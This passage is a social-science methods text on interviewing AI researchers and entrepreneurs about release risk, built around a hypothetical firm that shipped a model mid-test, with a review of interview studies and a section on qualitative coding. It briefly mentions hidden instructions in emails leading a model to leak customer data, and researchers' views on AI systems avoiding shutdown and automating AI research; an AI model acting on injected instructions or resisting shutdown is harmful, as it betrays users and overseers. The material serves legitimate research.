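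Suppose the safety engineer says, "By day six we had enough." This could be a technical claim about how many emails a test needs, a description of a process in which the team stops once the results settle, or an interpretation that a test is over when nobody expects a surprise. Döringer points out that researchers draw these distinctions during analysis rather than finding them in the knowledge itself. The interviewer therefore has to ask a follow-up question, perhaps just "Enough for what?", to tell these meanings apart later.

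Alexander Bogner and Wolfgang Menz distinguish three types of interview. An exploratory interview helps the researcher get oriented in an unfamiliar field and form first hypotheses. It suits a question such as "What can go wrong in a release, and who would notice?" In a systematising interview, the researcher collects the same information from everyone to compare their answers, for example to learn how often small AI companies release a model before a planned test has ended. Both types deal mainly with technical and process knowledge.

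In a theory-generating interview, the researcher tries to work out interpretive knowledge, the unspoken reasoning behind people's decisions, and build an explanation from it. This type suits the question of how people come to treat an unfinished test as good enough, which is closest to the study of risk-making practices. A project can use all three types of interview in turn, but it should not pool the answers, because the interviewees did not all hear the same questions.

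### Before the meeting

An interviewer who has read the company's release notes and the interviewee's papers and earlier interviews spends less time on matters already explained in public and can more easily recognise a rehearsed answer. Goldberg and Hildebrandt (2018), in *Expert interviews*, warn that an interviewer who doesn't know the subject may spend the whole meeting on basic explanations. Von Soest also recommends thinking beforehand about any motives the interviewee may have to conceal or distort information. For Larkmere's head of product, these might include loyalty to the founder and fear of being blamed for a leak.

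Goldberg and Hildebrandt advise sending a letter that explains the project, why the researcher chose the recipient, how long the interview will take and what will happen to the answers. They would leave out the hypotheses, which could influence what people say. A letter to Larkmere might describe a study of "how small companies decide that a model is ready for release, and how they deal with risk". It doesn't need to mention shortened tests, but it should mention risk, because people can't properly consent to a study if they have misunderstood its subject.

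The researcher and the interviewee also need to agree on terms, because people use the same words differently. "On the record" usually means the researcher may quote the person by name. "On background" usually means the researcher may use the information but attribute it only to a role, such as "an engineer at a small AI company". A founder who often talks to journalists may finish a story and then add that it was off the record. The researcher should settle in advance whether interviewees can withdraw a remark. The researcher will lose some material by allowing this, but it is fair to an engineer who has never dealt with the press.

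Goldberg and Hildebrandt consider a recording essential if interviews are the main source of data, but would do without one if the subject is so sensitive that a recorder would silence the person. Without a recording, the interviewer has to write down everything they remember straight after the interview. If they take notes during the interview, reaching for a pen just after an admission may signal that the person has said too much. Writing a little throughout the conversation makes that signal less obvious.

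### A topic guide for the Larkmere release

A topic guide usually contains a few main questions, each with possible follow-ups. This one is for a 45-minute interview with the safety engineer, held three weeks after the company released its model on the sixth day of a ten-day test.

1. "What do you work on here, and what was your part in the last release?" This is easy to answer and shows where the person stood in the process.
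2. "Please take me through that release, from the moment someone first suggested a date until customers had the model. Who was involved along the way?"
3. "What was the email test supposed to find out, and how did you arrive at ten working days?"
4. "What had you seen by the sixth day, and what did you make of it?" The interviewer doesn't mention the four odd results, so it means something if the engineer does.
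5. "What do you remember of the planning meeting the day before the launch?" Follow-ups: who spoke about the test, what they asked, and how the subject ended.
6. "What result would have made you ask for a delay?" The answer may reveal a threshold that nobody has written down.
7. "Tell me about the last time a test delayed a release, if that has ever happened."
8. "This is your public release note. Which work does 'safety testing' refer to here?"
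9. "Who would describe this release differently from you, and what would they say?" This may lead to the colleague who wrote the test and was on leave.
10. "What should I have asked you about?"

The interviewer shows the release note late in the interview because an interviewee who sees a document early may build the whole story around it. The release note is also a safe choice because it is public. If the interviewer showed the internal minutes instead, the engineer might guess which colleague had supplied them.

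An interviewer with ten questions and 45 minutes has less than five minutes for each, and the second question could easily take 15. Some of Döringer's interviewees talked at length and then had less time than they had promised. The interviewer should therefore decide beforehand which questions to keep if time runs short. Questions 2, 4 and 7 would make a reasonable 20-minute interview.

Small changes in wording can make a large difference to the answer.

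| Weak wording | What goes wrong | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you take safety seriously?" | Only one answer is acceptable | "Tell me about the last time a test delayed a release, if that has ever happened." |
| "Why did you cut the test short?" | It accuses the person and assumes that they decided | "What happened between the start of the test and the launch?" |
| "Do you usually finish your tests?" | People give a flattering average | "How many days did the test run before each of your last three releases?" |
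| "Was the test thorough, and did anyone object?" | The person can answer one half and skip the other | "What did people say when the results came up?" |
| "Is competition making this industry reckless?" | It invites an opinion about other companies | "When did a rival's launch last change your plans?" |

The stronger wordings are mostly about particular events, so interviewees have less room to answer with general statements of principle. But these wordings can also introduce assumptions. Without its final clause, the question about a delayed release implies that there has been one, and an obliging interviewee may exaggerate a minor postponement in order to answer it. A question about the last time something happened also yields only one case, which may not be typical.

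### During the conversation

Döringer combined the expert interview with the problem-centred interview, which the German researcher Andreas Witzel developed. The interviewer starts by asking broadly for a story, listens, and becomes more active as the conversation goes on. Döringer used this to study economic development in small Austrian cities, asking people to recount a project from the first idea to the present and say who was involved. Some found the opening unusual, but most told a chronological story and named other people without prompting. Question 2 of the Larkmere guide works the same way.

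After the story, the interviewer uses probes, which are short prompts for more detail. A pause, "What happened next?" or "Can you give me an example?" is often enough. In "mirroring", the interviewer restates what the person seems to mean so that they can correct it. Döringer suggested to one entrepreneur that politicians and businesses seemed to agree on how to handle regional problems. The entrepreneur confirmed that they coordinated well, but added that businesspeople did not want politicians to manipulate them. At Larkmere, the interviewer might say, "So the safety team cleared the launch," and see whether the engineer corrects it.

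Someone who is tired or eager to please may accept the interviewer's mirroring even when it misstates their view, so a correction is better evidence of what they think than a yes. If an answer remains vague, Goldberg and Hildebrandt suggest asking the question again later in different words. The interviewer can also point out a contradiction, preferably near the end, when any tension this causes will do less damage to the interview.

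Rainer Trinczek, a contributor to the handbook that Bührmann reviews, recommends a more argumentative style for interviews about companies, although many textbooks tell interviewers to intervene as little as possible. Trinczek would keep the emphasis on storytelling in interviews about private life. An interviewer could tell Larkmere's founder, "Some people would say that you can't learn much from six days of a ten-day test." The founder may then give reasons that a polite question would not have drawn out. But the rest of the interview could become a defence of the company, so it makes sense to hear the founder's story first.

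Interviewees ask questions too. The lobbyists in Goldberg and Hildebrandt's example often replied, "What do you think?" People who work on AI may well want to know whether the interviewer expects a catastrophe. Goldberg and Hildebrandt recommend steering the conversation back to the interviewee's view and, if the person insists, briefly giving an opinion while acknowledging that others see it differently. Some of von Soest's interviewees asked what other people had said, a question that an interviewer at a company of 40 people should never answer.

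When an interviewee can't answer a question, Goldberg and Hildebrandt suggest asking for a gut feeling, reasoning that uncertain data is better than none. This is reasonable for a question like "Roughly how many tests ran late last year?" It is less helpful for the probability that AI will cause a disaster, because someone who has never thought about it can still give a number. The interviewer should at least ask how they arrived at it.

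At the end of the interview, the interviewer can ask who else to talk to and whether a second conversation would be possible. People sometimes say the most interesting thing after the recorder is off, and the interviewer must then ask permission to use it. Straight afterwards, the interviewer should note any interruptions, who else could hear, where the person hesitated or seemed to recite a prepared answer, and anything the interviewer said that may have steered an answer.

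### Who the interviewee thinks is asking

People adjust what they say to the person they believe they are talking to. In *Zwischen Definition und Deutung*, Rosenbaum (2026) analyses ten expert interviews about new software at a research institution and treats them as social situations in which both sides develop, negotiate and limit meanings. Bogner and Menz describe several roles that an interviewee may assign to the interviewer.

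An engineer who sees the interviewer as a colleague will use shorthand and go into detail that an outsider could not follow. The engineer may also leave out whatever "everybody knows", such as the assumption that odd results come from faulty software, even though that assumption may be the most important finding for a study of risk.

A lay interviewer hears fuller explanations and can ask naive questions such as "What counts as a blocker?" If two people at Larkmere give different answers, the researcher has found a disagreement that a colleague would probably not have thought to ask about. Insiders may also regard a young academic as harmless and speak more freely, as von Soest notes. However, an engineer may spend half an hour explaining what a language model is.

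Interviewees who see the interviewer as a critic may give short answers or repeat the official position. In their study of expert interviews in higher education, Malli and Sackl-Sharif (2015) discuss interviewees who perceived the interviewers as evaluators. An interviewer seen as a critic can still learn how people defend a decision, which helps in a study of public justifications but much less in reconstructing a meeting.

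Interviewees may also see the interviewer as an ally. A safety engineer who has lost an argument at work may hope that a published study will change the outcome, and a founder may hope for favourable publicity. Interviewees who see the interviewer this way can be generous with time, contacts and documents, but they choose what to share with their cause in mind. They may also feel betrayed if the study does not take their side.

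Interviewers can influence these perceptions but not control them. Their age, gender, employer and source of funding all matter. A grant from an AI safety charity might make an interviewer look like an ally to the safety engineer and a critic to the founder. Some differences between their answers would then reflect the grant. A second interviewer with a different background can check for this by talking to some of the same people.

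### Researchers and entrepreneurs

Researchers may respond to an uncomfortable question with technical detail. Larkmere's safety engineer, if asked whether the test ran long enough, might spend ten minutes on how to measure an attack's success rate. The interviewer can bring the conversation back to a decision by asking, "With that number in front of you on the sixth day, what would you have done?" Technical detail isn't always an evasion, though. If the engineer mentions that the test had not yet reached emails with attachments, that gap may be the most important fact about the release.

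Founders have usually told their company's story many times, to investors, customers and the press. The story tends to have a problem, a bold decision and a happy result, and the founder may present a shortened test as a sign of speed. Interviewers can save time by letting the founder finish, then asking for what the story lacks, such as dates, names, a decision the founder reversed, or what the founder had promised investors about the launch. Asking a founder to predict the future of AI will probably just produce another pitch.

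Von Soest found a similar difference between ranks when studying political interference in the tax administrations of two African countries. Leaders gave a generally positive account, while tax officers in one country described politicians interfering in their daily work. Mid-level employees have less practice at giving polished accounts, and they often remember the details better because they dealt with the matter every day. Some AI developers are both researchers and founders, and may switch between these two ways of answering when a question becomes difficult.

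### Remote and repeat interviews

Goldberg and Hildebrandt prefer to meet in person because it is easier to create a relaxed atmosphere and notice gestures. On the telephone, people may multitask or hang up, and by email they have an incentive to answer briefly. Von Soest is more optimistic about video calls, which cost less, allow more interviews and can still build trust. Video calls with AI developers are riskier because a work computer may transcribe the conversation automatically or colleagues may overhear it. Using a personal device outside the office is safer.

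Interviewing the same person twice can show how their account changes. The researcher might speak to Larkmere's engineer soon after the release and again once the remaining four days of testing are over. If the test finds a serious fault, the engineer may remember having been more worried than they said at the time. With only the later interview, the researcher would have no record of the earlier account. But by the second interview the engineer knows what interests the researcher and may have prepared for it.

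### Interviews conducted by AI systems

AI systems can now conduct interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude that asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what they hoped it would give them, some said they wanted more time with their families.

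The interviewees were users of a company's product who had volunteered to be interviewed by it about their hopes and fears, so even a sample this large can't represent people in general. AI-run interviews can also be short. Anthropic's earlier ones, with 1,250 professionals, lasted about 10 to 15 minutes, which would barely be enough time for the second question in the Larkmere guide.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a human interviewer about asking for help with their studies. Median interview times were almost the same, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected about 65% more text. The humans got longer individual answers, though this difference could be due to chance. Coders rated the answers for specific detail on a five-point scale,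 and the averages were 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the humans. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points.

Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI skipped questions, a total of 22 times, while none of the 21 who talked to a person skipped any. This would be a serious weakness in a study of risk, because a skipped question may be the one that matters. The comparison favored the AI in some ways, because the human interviewers were not experts and had to type, but the AI was also at a disadvantage because it was a small model that the researchers ran on their own computers. Guven and colleagues do not recommend replacing expert interviewers with AI.

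An interviewer can collect many answers without following them up. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice model from June 2025 interview 15 students about their use of AI, then examined everything it said. The model asked for an example or more detail about an answer in only about 9% of the turns where it asked a question. In about 29% of those turns it asked several questions at once, although its instructions were to ask one at a time, and students often answered only the first. It also tended to endorse people's claims. If an interviewer tells an engineer that six days of testing sounds sensible, the engineer will find it harder to express a doubt.

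Five of the 15 students in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. *MimiTalk* (2025), which presents its own AI interviewing tool, also reports franker answers on sensitive subjects such as academic integrity, but it found human interviewers better at noticing emotional nuances and cultural assumptions. One student in the Zhang study felt no need to "delve deeper" into the answers without a human listener. People may therefore admit more to an AI interviewer but explain less. Neither study involved AI developers, who may have more to lose from answering frankly.

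Newer models can probably ask better follow-up questions, and researchers can run a second check on each question before the model asks it. Improving trust may be harder. One student said an AI interview suggested that a company "didn't have time to sit down". A founder or senior researcher invited to talk to a bot may conclude the same about the study and decline.

Interviewing large numbers of people could help with questions that they avoid answering directly. In a list experiment, one group sees several harmless statements and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I have released a model before a planned safety test ended". People report only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.6 and 1.9, an estimated 30% of people have done it. With 23 people and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error would be about 80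 percentage points either way, although Von Soest suggests that comparing the groups gives some indication even with few interviewees. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take roughly 1,500 people, which is feasible for an AI interviewer if that many developers agree to take part.

An AI interviewer therefore seems best suited to systematising interviews, such as asking hundreds of companies how many days their last three tests ran. Reconstructing a single release depends more on follow-up questions. When Larkmere's engineer mentions the software fault from last time, the interviewer has to think to ask who confirmed it.

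## What interviews with AI researchers and entrepreneurs have found

Seven of the main studies, published between 2020 and 2026, draw on 374 interviews in total. Few of the interviewers took the Larkmere topic guide's approach of asking people to reconstruct a particular release. Most asked what developers thought about responsibility, ethics or the future of the technology, so the studies are better evidence of developers' views than of their practices.

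### Who developers hold responsible

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people who worked on AI in Australia, seven each from companies, government and universities. The interviewees' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The interviews averaged 48 minutes. Orr and Davis asked people about their work, their routine during a project, and where fairness and ethics came into it. They left "ethics" undefined to hear what interviewees meant by it.

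The interviewees held many parties responsible. They thought the law, their employer and the client decided what to build and within what limits, and that users and even the system shared responsibility for the results once the product was in use. One developer said there was always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Most clients did not understand the technical choices, so developers made these alone and accepted some responsibility for them. One worried that developers make trade-offs without understanding what they mean for other people. Another did not want to spend a week on a task when there was only an afternoon for it.

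This is good evidence that developers in three sectors had similar ways of placing responsibility elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that clients really had the power, because Orr and Davis interviewed no clients. A client might have said that they relied on the developer to point out problems. Interviewees were also often reluctant to give details of their systems, and Orr and Davis use the interviews to study the culture of AI design rather than to record how anyone built a particular product. One interviewee praised the employer as highly ethical but couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for. Orr and Davis take this as a sign that a general belief in the company's ethics mattered more than its specific rules. It could also mean the rules had little effect on the work.

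Responsibility has become harder to assign since then, because AI agents take actions as well as giving answers. Eight of the 35 IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said it was unclear who should be held responsible for what an agent did. Several teams had each built part of one product, which made it hard to trace a failure to any of them. One developer called the agent just a tool and thought the office worker using it would be to blame if it failed, while another didn't want an employee to lose their job over an agent's mistake.

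Developers may also disagree about what accountability means. According to *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism*, some see it as a virtue that they and their systems must live up to, and others see it as a mechanism. An interviewer who hears "we are accountable for this" should therefore ask what happened the last time something went wrong.

### Which complaints people take seriously

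*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 remote interviews from early 2021 to late 2023. Widder selected people in a range of positions and also used referrals. Most worked for companies, from start-ups to multinationals, and others were open-source contributors, academics or activists who opposed local policing and prison technology. Widder had no fixed set of questions but often asked what work people were most excited about and what they saw as a chore. These questions suit a study of risk because they don't mention ethics or safety, so interviewees have less reason to give a respectable answer.

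The chore they named most often was the paperwork for releasing a new system. It included ethics questionnaires and often model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works. One engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for one product, and her colleagues left them to her from then on.

Widder argues that complaints about AI gain legitimacy when expressed in numbers, and that colleagues tend to dismiss concerns based on personal experience. This bears on Beck's question about what counts as proof. At Larkmere, people could discuss the four odd results because somebody had counted them. An engineer uneasy about emails with attachments would have had no number to cite, because nobody had tested such emails. If Widder is right, a team that trusts only measurements may give most weight to the risks it already tests for.

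Teams also have good reason to prefer measurements, because other people can check them. Widder accepts that measuring unequal performance has been crucial in getting people to take AI ethics seriously, and proposes "humble technical practices" that make clear what a measurement leaves out. A simple example would be a test report that lists untested features.

The study can show that such dismissals happen and how they work, but not how often they happen. Some interviewees described concerns their employers had already failed to address, so the sample may contain more failed complaints than successful ones. A fieldworker could test the argument by following every complaint in one company from the day someone raised it.

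### How investors, customers and publications influence a model

Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage AI start-ups in the United States for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. They found participants through online posts, emails and personal contacts. When medical regulation and crowdfunding kept coming up, they looked for more companies with experience of either. They asked about each company's aims, funding, data, models and ways of measuring performance, and left social and ethical questions to the end.

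Outsiders' expectations affected technical work in several ways, including how accuracy was reported. Investors and clients with little technical knowledge wanted to see accuracy above 90%, and one entrepreneur described switching from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy to get there. Top-3 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's first three guesses. If a model labels 100 images and the right label is its first guess for 70, among its first three for 84 and among its first five for 91, the switch lets the company truthfully report 91% instead of 84% without improving the model. A customer who relies on the first guess will still get the wrong label for 30 of the 100 images.

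Comparisons with competitors also affected the choice of data. One entrepreneur had included varied data so that the model would work in more situations. The varied data lowered the model's scores, and the company lost credibility compared with rivals that used more uniform data. A start-up in this position has a reason to narrow its data, even though its product may then fail for people or in conditions that the data left out.

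Investors can also influence the timetable. One entrepreneur pointed out that AI products need expensive data labelling and continuous monitoring, which ordinary software often doesn't need. Investors who judge an AI company by their experience of ordinary software may therefore set deadlines that leave too little time for this work.

Several start-up entrepreneurs found it slow and expensive to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Some worked in regulatory grey areas instead, and gained credibility by publishing their model's details and performance in academic journals or white papers. Journal review is a weaker check than FDA approval, because reviewers usually read about a product without testing it. Many companies adapted models that universities or large technology companies had trained and published, which saved money but could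 pass the same flaw to many products. Prestige also influenced which techniques companies chose. One chief technology officer had settled on deep learning, the technique behind most well-known AI systems, before the company had collected any data.

Entrepreneurs also resisted these pressures. Some turned down investors whose plans conflicted with theirs, and five used crowdfunding, which several saw as a way to keep control. One company had refused client requests it was uncomfortable with. Three entrepreneurs described designing their algorithms to work equally well for different demographic groups. Not every company could afford to resist, and one entrepreneur called being able to decline money a luxury.

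Winecoff and Watkins conclude that entrepreneurs exaggerated in their marketing but tried to maintain scientific standards internally. The second claim is less secure because it relies on the word of people who had just described adjusting their message to please an audience, and they were speaking to university researchers, who admire scientific standards. The study provides stronger evidence of how pressure can affect a model, because entrepreneurs had little to gain by admitting that they had switched measures. It doesn't show how common any of this is, and Winecoff and Watkins say that they did not reach saturation on any theme. The interviews also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought far more money into the industry.

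### What makes developers act on a risk

Before the interviews at IBM, each developer was given eight principles, such as fairness and accountability, and chose the three that concerned them most in their product. They then rated how relevant the risks under those three principles were. Lee and colleagues drew five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order. Ranking is useful because developers could otherwise easily say that every risk matters.

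Developers also completed a "bow-tie" diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. They put the risk in the middle, then added its causes and consequences, with the safeguards against each. At Larkmere, the risk might be that the model gives away another customer's data. Hidden instructions in an email would be a cause, and a filter for such instructions would be a safeguard. The consequence would be that a stranger receives the data, and requiring a person to approve each reply could prevent that.

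When explaining their rankings, 14 of the 35 developers said they prioritised risks that would make the agent worse at its task. Thirteen mentioned risks that would put users off, 12 mentioned serious failures after release, and 11 mentioned legal or regulatory trouble. Some developers ranked a risk higher because nobody knew how to fix it, or lower because they trusted the underlying technology. One worried less about an agent inventing software functions, partly because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". This may have been a fair judgement about that product, but such confidence becomes hazardous if the team changes the model without checking again.

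The most common obstacle was engineering work, which 22 developers mentioned. Each safeguard added complexity to an already complicated system and needed maintenance after release. Twelve also described a trade-off with performance, because an agent with fewer tools or less freedom is often less useful. Lee and colleagues see this as the central tension in such products, because companies create new risks by making them more autonomous, and developers then reduce those risks by limiting that autonomy.

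Many developers limited their agents anyway. Fifteen restricted them to more predictable actions or responses, eight limited the tools they could use, and nine controlled which data or tools they could reach. Developers were often frank about the weaknesses of their safeguards. Seventeen worried about inconsistent safeguards, many of which relied on language models and could make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent. One developer called a disclaimer "a crappy solution". Such remarks make the accounts more believable, since people who only wanted to impress the interviewer would probably have left them out.

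The ranking task can't give an overall ranking of risks for all 35 products. Someone who rated 15 risks as relevant had only a one-in-three chance of seeing any particular one among the five they ranked, and risks they considered irrelevant could not appear there. The reasons people gave are therefore more useful than the ranks. The finding that developers paid less attention to privacy also needs some care. Fourteen of them raised leaks of confidential or personal information, though they may have been thinking mainly of leaks that would upset a client.

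The interviewer and the three people who coded the transcripts worked at IBM at the time, so some developers may not have wanted to tell a colleague that their team had released something unsafe. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether the safeguards in the bow-tie diagrams worked. Within those limits, the study is good evidence of why experienced developers at one large company added safeguards or put them off.

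### Mixed feelings in 2020 and 2023

In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) studied how AI developers deal with decisions where there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Vaast conducted 55 semi-structured interviews in 2020 and another 43 in 2023, and found that developers experienced this ambivalence in their work and looked for ways to address it. In an earlier dissertation, Hagtvedt (2019) described people creating new AI technologies who foresaw both good and bad results from their work and felt ambivalent about it. Such mixed feelings therefore existed before ChatGPT and don't depend on one product or public controversy.

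Interviewing in two rounds avoids relying on people's memories, but change is still hard to measure with groups of this size. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second expressed a view, and both were separate random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from almost zero to about 40 percentage points. The people in the second round may also differ from those in the first in their jobs or experience. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce that problem, though people who had left the industry because they strongly disapproved of it might be the hardest to find again.

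A study with two rounds of interviews is better suited to tracing how developers' reasons change. In a study of risk, the interviewer could ask in each round about the most recent safeguard someone had postponed. Even then, a difference between the 2020 and 2023 interviews could have several causes, including the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT.

### What researchers believe about advanced AI

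In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates found 92 of them through lists of papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference. Gates (2022) said in a talk that the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about them. Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to run a company, whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

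About 75% of the researchers said at some point that such general AI would eventually exist. They were more divided on whether it would be dangerous. Of the 95 who responded to the argument that systems would fail to do what their designers intended, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 that it was invalid, so at least 18 said both.

The level of support therefore depends on who counts as a supporter. It was 58% if this includes everyone who ever accepted the argument, but at most 39% if it excludes anyone who ever rejected it. Many of these researchers seem to have been forming an opinion during the conversation, which a single percentage doesn't show.

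Gates often argued back, which is the opposite of what Goldberg and Hildebrandt recommend. When Gates contacted the participants five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This approach is good for learning which objections researchers raise and how they respond to counterarguments, but less suitable for finding out what they believed beforehand. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because the interviews predate ChatGPT and several important models that appeared in the spring of 2022.

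*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examines the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and design ever better successors. It draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former researchers at frontier laboratories. The interviews covered how automation might happen, whether companies would release the resulting models, and what governments should do.

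Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make other risks worse or that change would come too fast for institutions to keep up. Few people in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their greatest worry, but the questions and samples were too different for the two findings to contradict each other. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and some of those who agreed had published on the subject. Another ten came through referrals or contacts from a training programme for AI safety research, although the interviewers also asked for people who would disagree.

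Researchers at frontier laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. This does not necessarily contradict MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people closest to the work have more doubts than its committed users. Laboratory researchers are often both close to the work and committed to it, and they were forecasting rather than judging a test they had run.

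Interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. One was that laboratory staff had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Another was that people who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to join a laboratory. Sceptics pointed out that laboratories have investors to impress. Academics described a culture in which reviewers reward criticism, and one said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Publication norms may affect which risks academics study, as well as what they are willing to say about them. Laboratory staff, by contrast, said that their leaders encouraged these discussions. This is one of the study's few reports of practice, and it does not show that the companies acted to reduce the risks they discussed.

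Many interviewees also expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. The most common reason was to avoid helping competitors, and another was that computing power used to serve customers isn't available for research. Others expected the need for revenue to force companies to release the models, and a start-up founder thought researchers underestimated how often laboratories have to raise money. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 interviewees expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use, but in the results section only half of the 20 people with a clear answer did. The two counts may use different definitions, but the second shows less agreement.

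The interviews are good evidence of how this group reasoned in the summer of 2025. They can't establish how many researchers share these views, whether the forecasts are right, or what the laboratories do about the risk.

### Which findings recur

Some findings appear in studies with quite different interviewees and questions, while others depend on a single project.

| Finding | Studies | What the evidence concerns |
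|---|---|---|
| Developers place some responsibility for harm with other people | Orr and Davis; Lee and colleagues | Mostly perception |
| Clients, investors or business goals affect technical priorities | Orr and Davis; Winecoff and Watkins; Lee and colleagues | Reported practice |
| Some developers reduce risks despite the cost | Winecoff and Watkins; Lee and colleagues | Reported practice |
| Developers feel ambivalent about their work | Hagtvedt; Vaast | Perception |
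| Complaints with numbers get more respect than personal experience | Widder | Reported practice |
| Safeguards often make AI agents less autonomous | Lee and colleagues | Reported practice |
| Laboratory staff see a clearer path to automated AI research than academics do | Field and colleagues | Perception |

The best-supported finding is that commercial pressure affects technical work. Australian practitioners, American entrepreneurs and IBM developers all described it, and their accounts include details such as a changed accuracy measure and a postponed safeguard. But these studies all rely on interviews, so they could share the same error. Interviewees at each level pointed to someone with more power or money. Developers said that clients and employers set the limits, and entrepreneurs, who are often the employers, described pressure from investors.

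Pressure may pass down from investors to engineers in this way, but people at every level may also prefer to attribute an awkward decision to someone above them. None of the three studies set out to interview the investors or clients concerned, who might have described founders promising dates that nobody had asked for. At Larkmere, the founder said a large client had been promised a launch date. An interviewer would need to ask the client whether the date mattered and whether anyone had mentioned that the test would still be running.

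## Turning notes and transcripts into findings about risk

A study of one release at Larkmere could easily produce 300 pages of field notes and transcripts, too many for anyone to check a claim from memory. Researchers therefore label passages so they can find, compare and count them. They call this coding, though it has nothing to do with programming. Li and Abramson (2025), in *Ethnography and Machine Learning*, describe it as indexing. A coded set of transcripts can support a statement such as "developers end tests early", but showing that ending tests early creates a risk requires a further argument about cause and effect.

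### From first labels to a codebook

The researcher reads all the notes and transcripts, then writes a short label beside each relevant passage, staying close to what the person said or did. When Larkmere's safety engineer says "By day six we had enough", the label might be "six days enough". The founder's remark that the test had found nothing serious might be labeled "nothing serious found". On a second reading, the researcher could merge both into "test judged sufficient". Merging too eagerly loses information, such as whether a test stopped because the results had settled or because the launch date had arrived.

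*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of how computer security teams use language models, illustrates this process. The researchers coded four transcripts together to draft a codebook of defined labels. They then coded the rest in rounds of three or four, revising the codebook each time. They first used separate codes for writing scripts and for writing rules that detect attacks, then merged them into one theme, security engineering. After coding more interviews, they split that theme into rule development and tool development. They stopped recruiting because interviews 19 to 25 had added nothing substantial.

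A useful codebook entry includes exclusions. For example, coders might apply the label "shortened test" when a speaker reports that a release went out before a planned safety test had ended, but not to general complaints that tests are too short or to stories about other companies. A separate code can record whether the speaker ended the test, saw it end, or only heard about it.

### Checking the labels with a second coder

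A second coder then applies the codebook to the same passages without seeing the first coder's labels. Suppose both coders check 100 passages for the code "shortened test".

| | Second coder applies the code | Second coder does not |
|---|---|---|
| First coder applies the code | 5 | 5 |
| First coder does not | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 passages, so their raw agreement is 0.90. But each coder applied the code to only 10 passages. If they had scattered those labels at random, both would apply the code to a given passage with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and both would leave it off with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. They would therefore agree 0.82 of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

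κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

Rare codes need this check because raw agreement can be high even when the coders agree on almost none of the passages that either of them marked. If the second coder had never applied the code, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0. With a common code that both coders apply to 45 passages and neither applies to another 45, the same raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. Admissions of a skipped or shortened test are usually rare. In the example above, researchers could truthfully report five such admissions if they require both coders to agree, or 15 if one coder is enough.

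Kappa depends heavily on how common the code is. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives two examples in which a pair of rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 cases, but kappa differs because the condition is more common in one example. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a code with raw agreement of 0.93 and a kappa of only 0.20. A low kappa for a rare code may therefore mean the sample contained too few examples to judge. Researchers can publish all four counts, add passages likely to contain the code, and discuss each disagreement.

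Some qualitative researchers reject such scores altogether because they regard coding as interpretation and expect two well-informed readers to notice different things. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) makes a version of this argument after its own coders scored 0.2 on a similar measure, though that score also gave the team an incentive to doubt the measure. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) acknowledges that a coder whose readings change over time may be coming to understand the material better. In one of its datasets, apparent coding errors rose modestly towards the end, which might also mean that the coders were tired.

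The objection is strongest for codes such as "uneasy about the launch", where disagreement between coders may reveal a real ambiguity. It is weaker for "shortened test", because the speaker either reported one or didn't. Coders can also agree perfectly and still be wrong, since two sociologists who have never run a safety test may misread a technical remark in the same way.

### Looking for cases that do not fit

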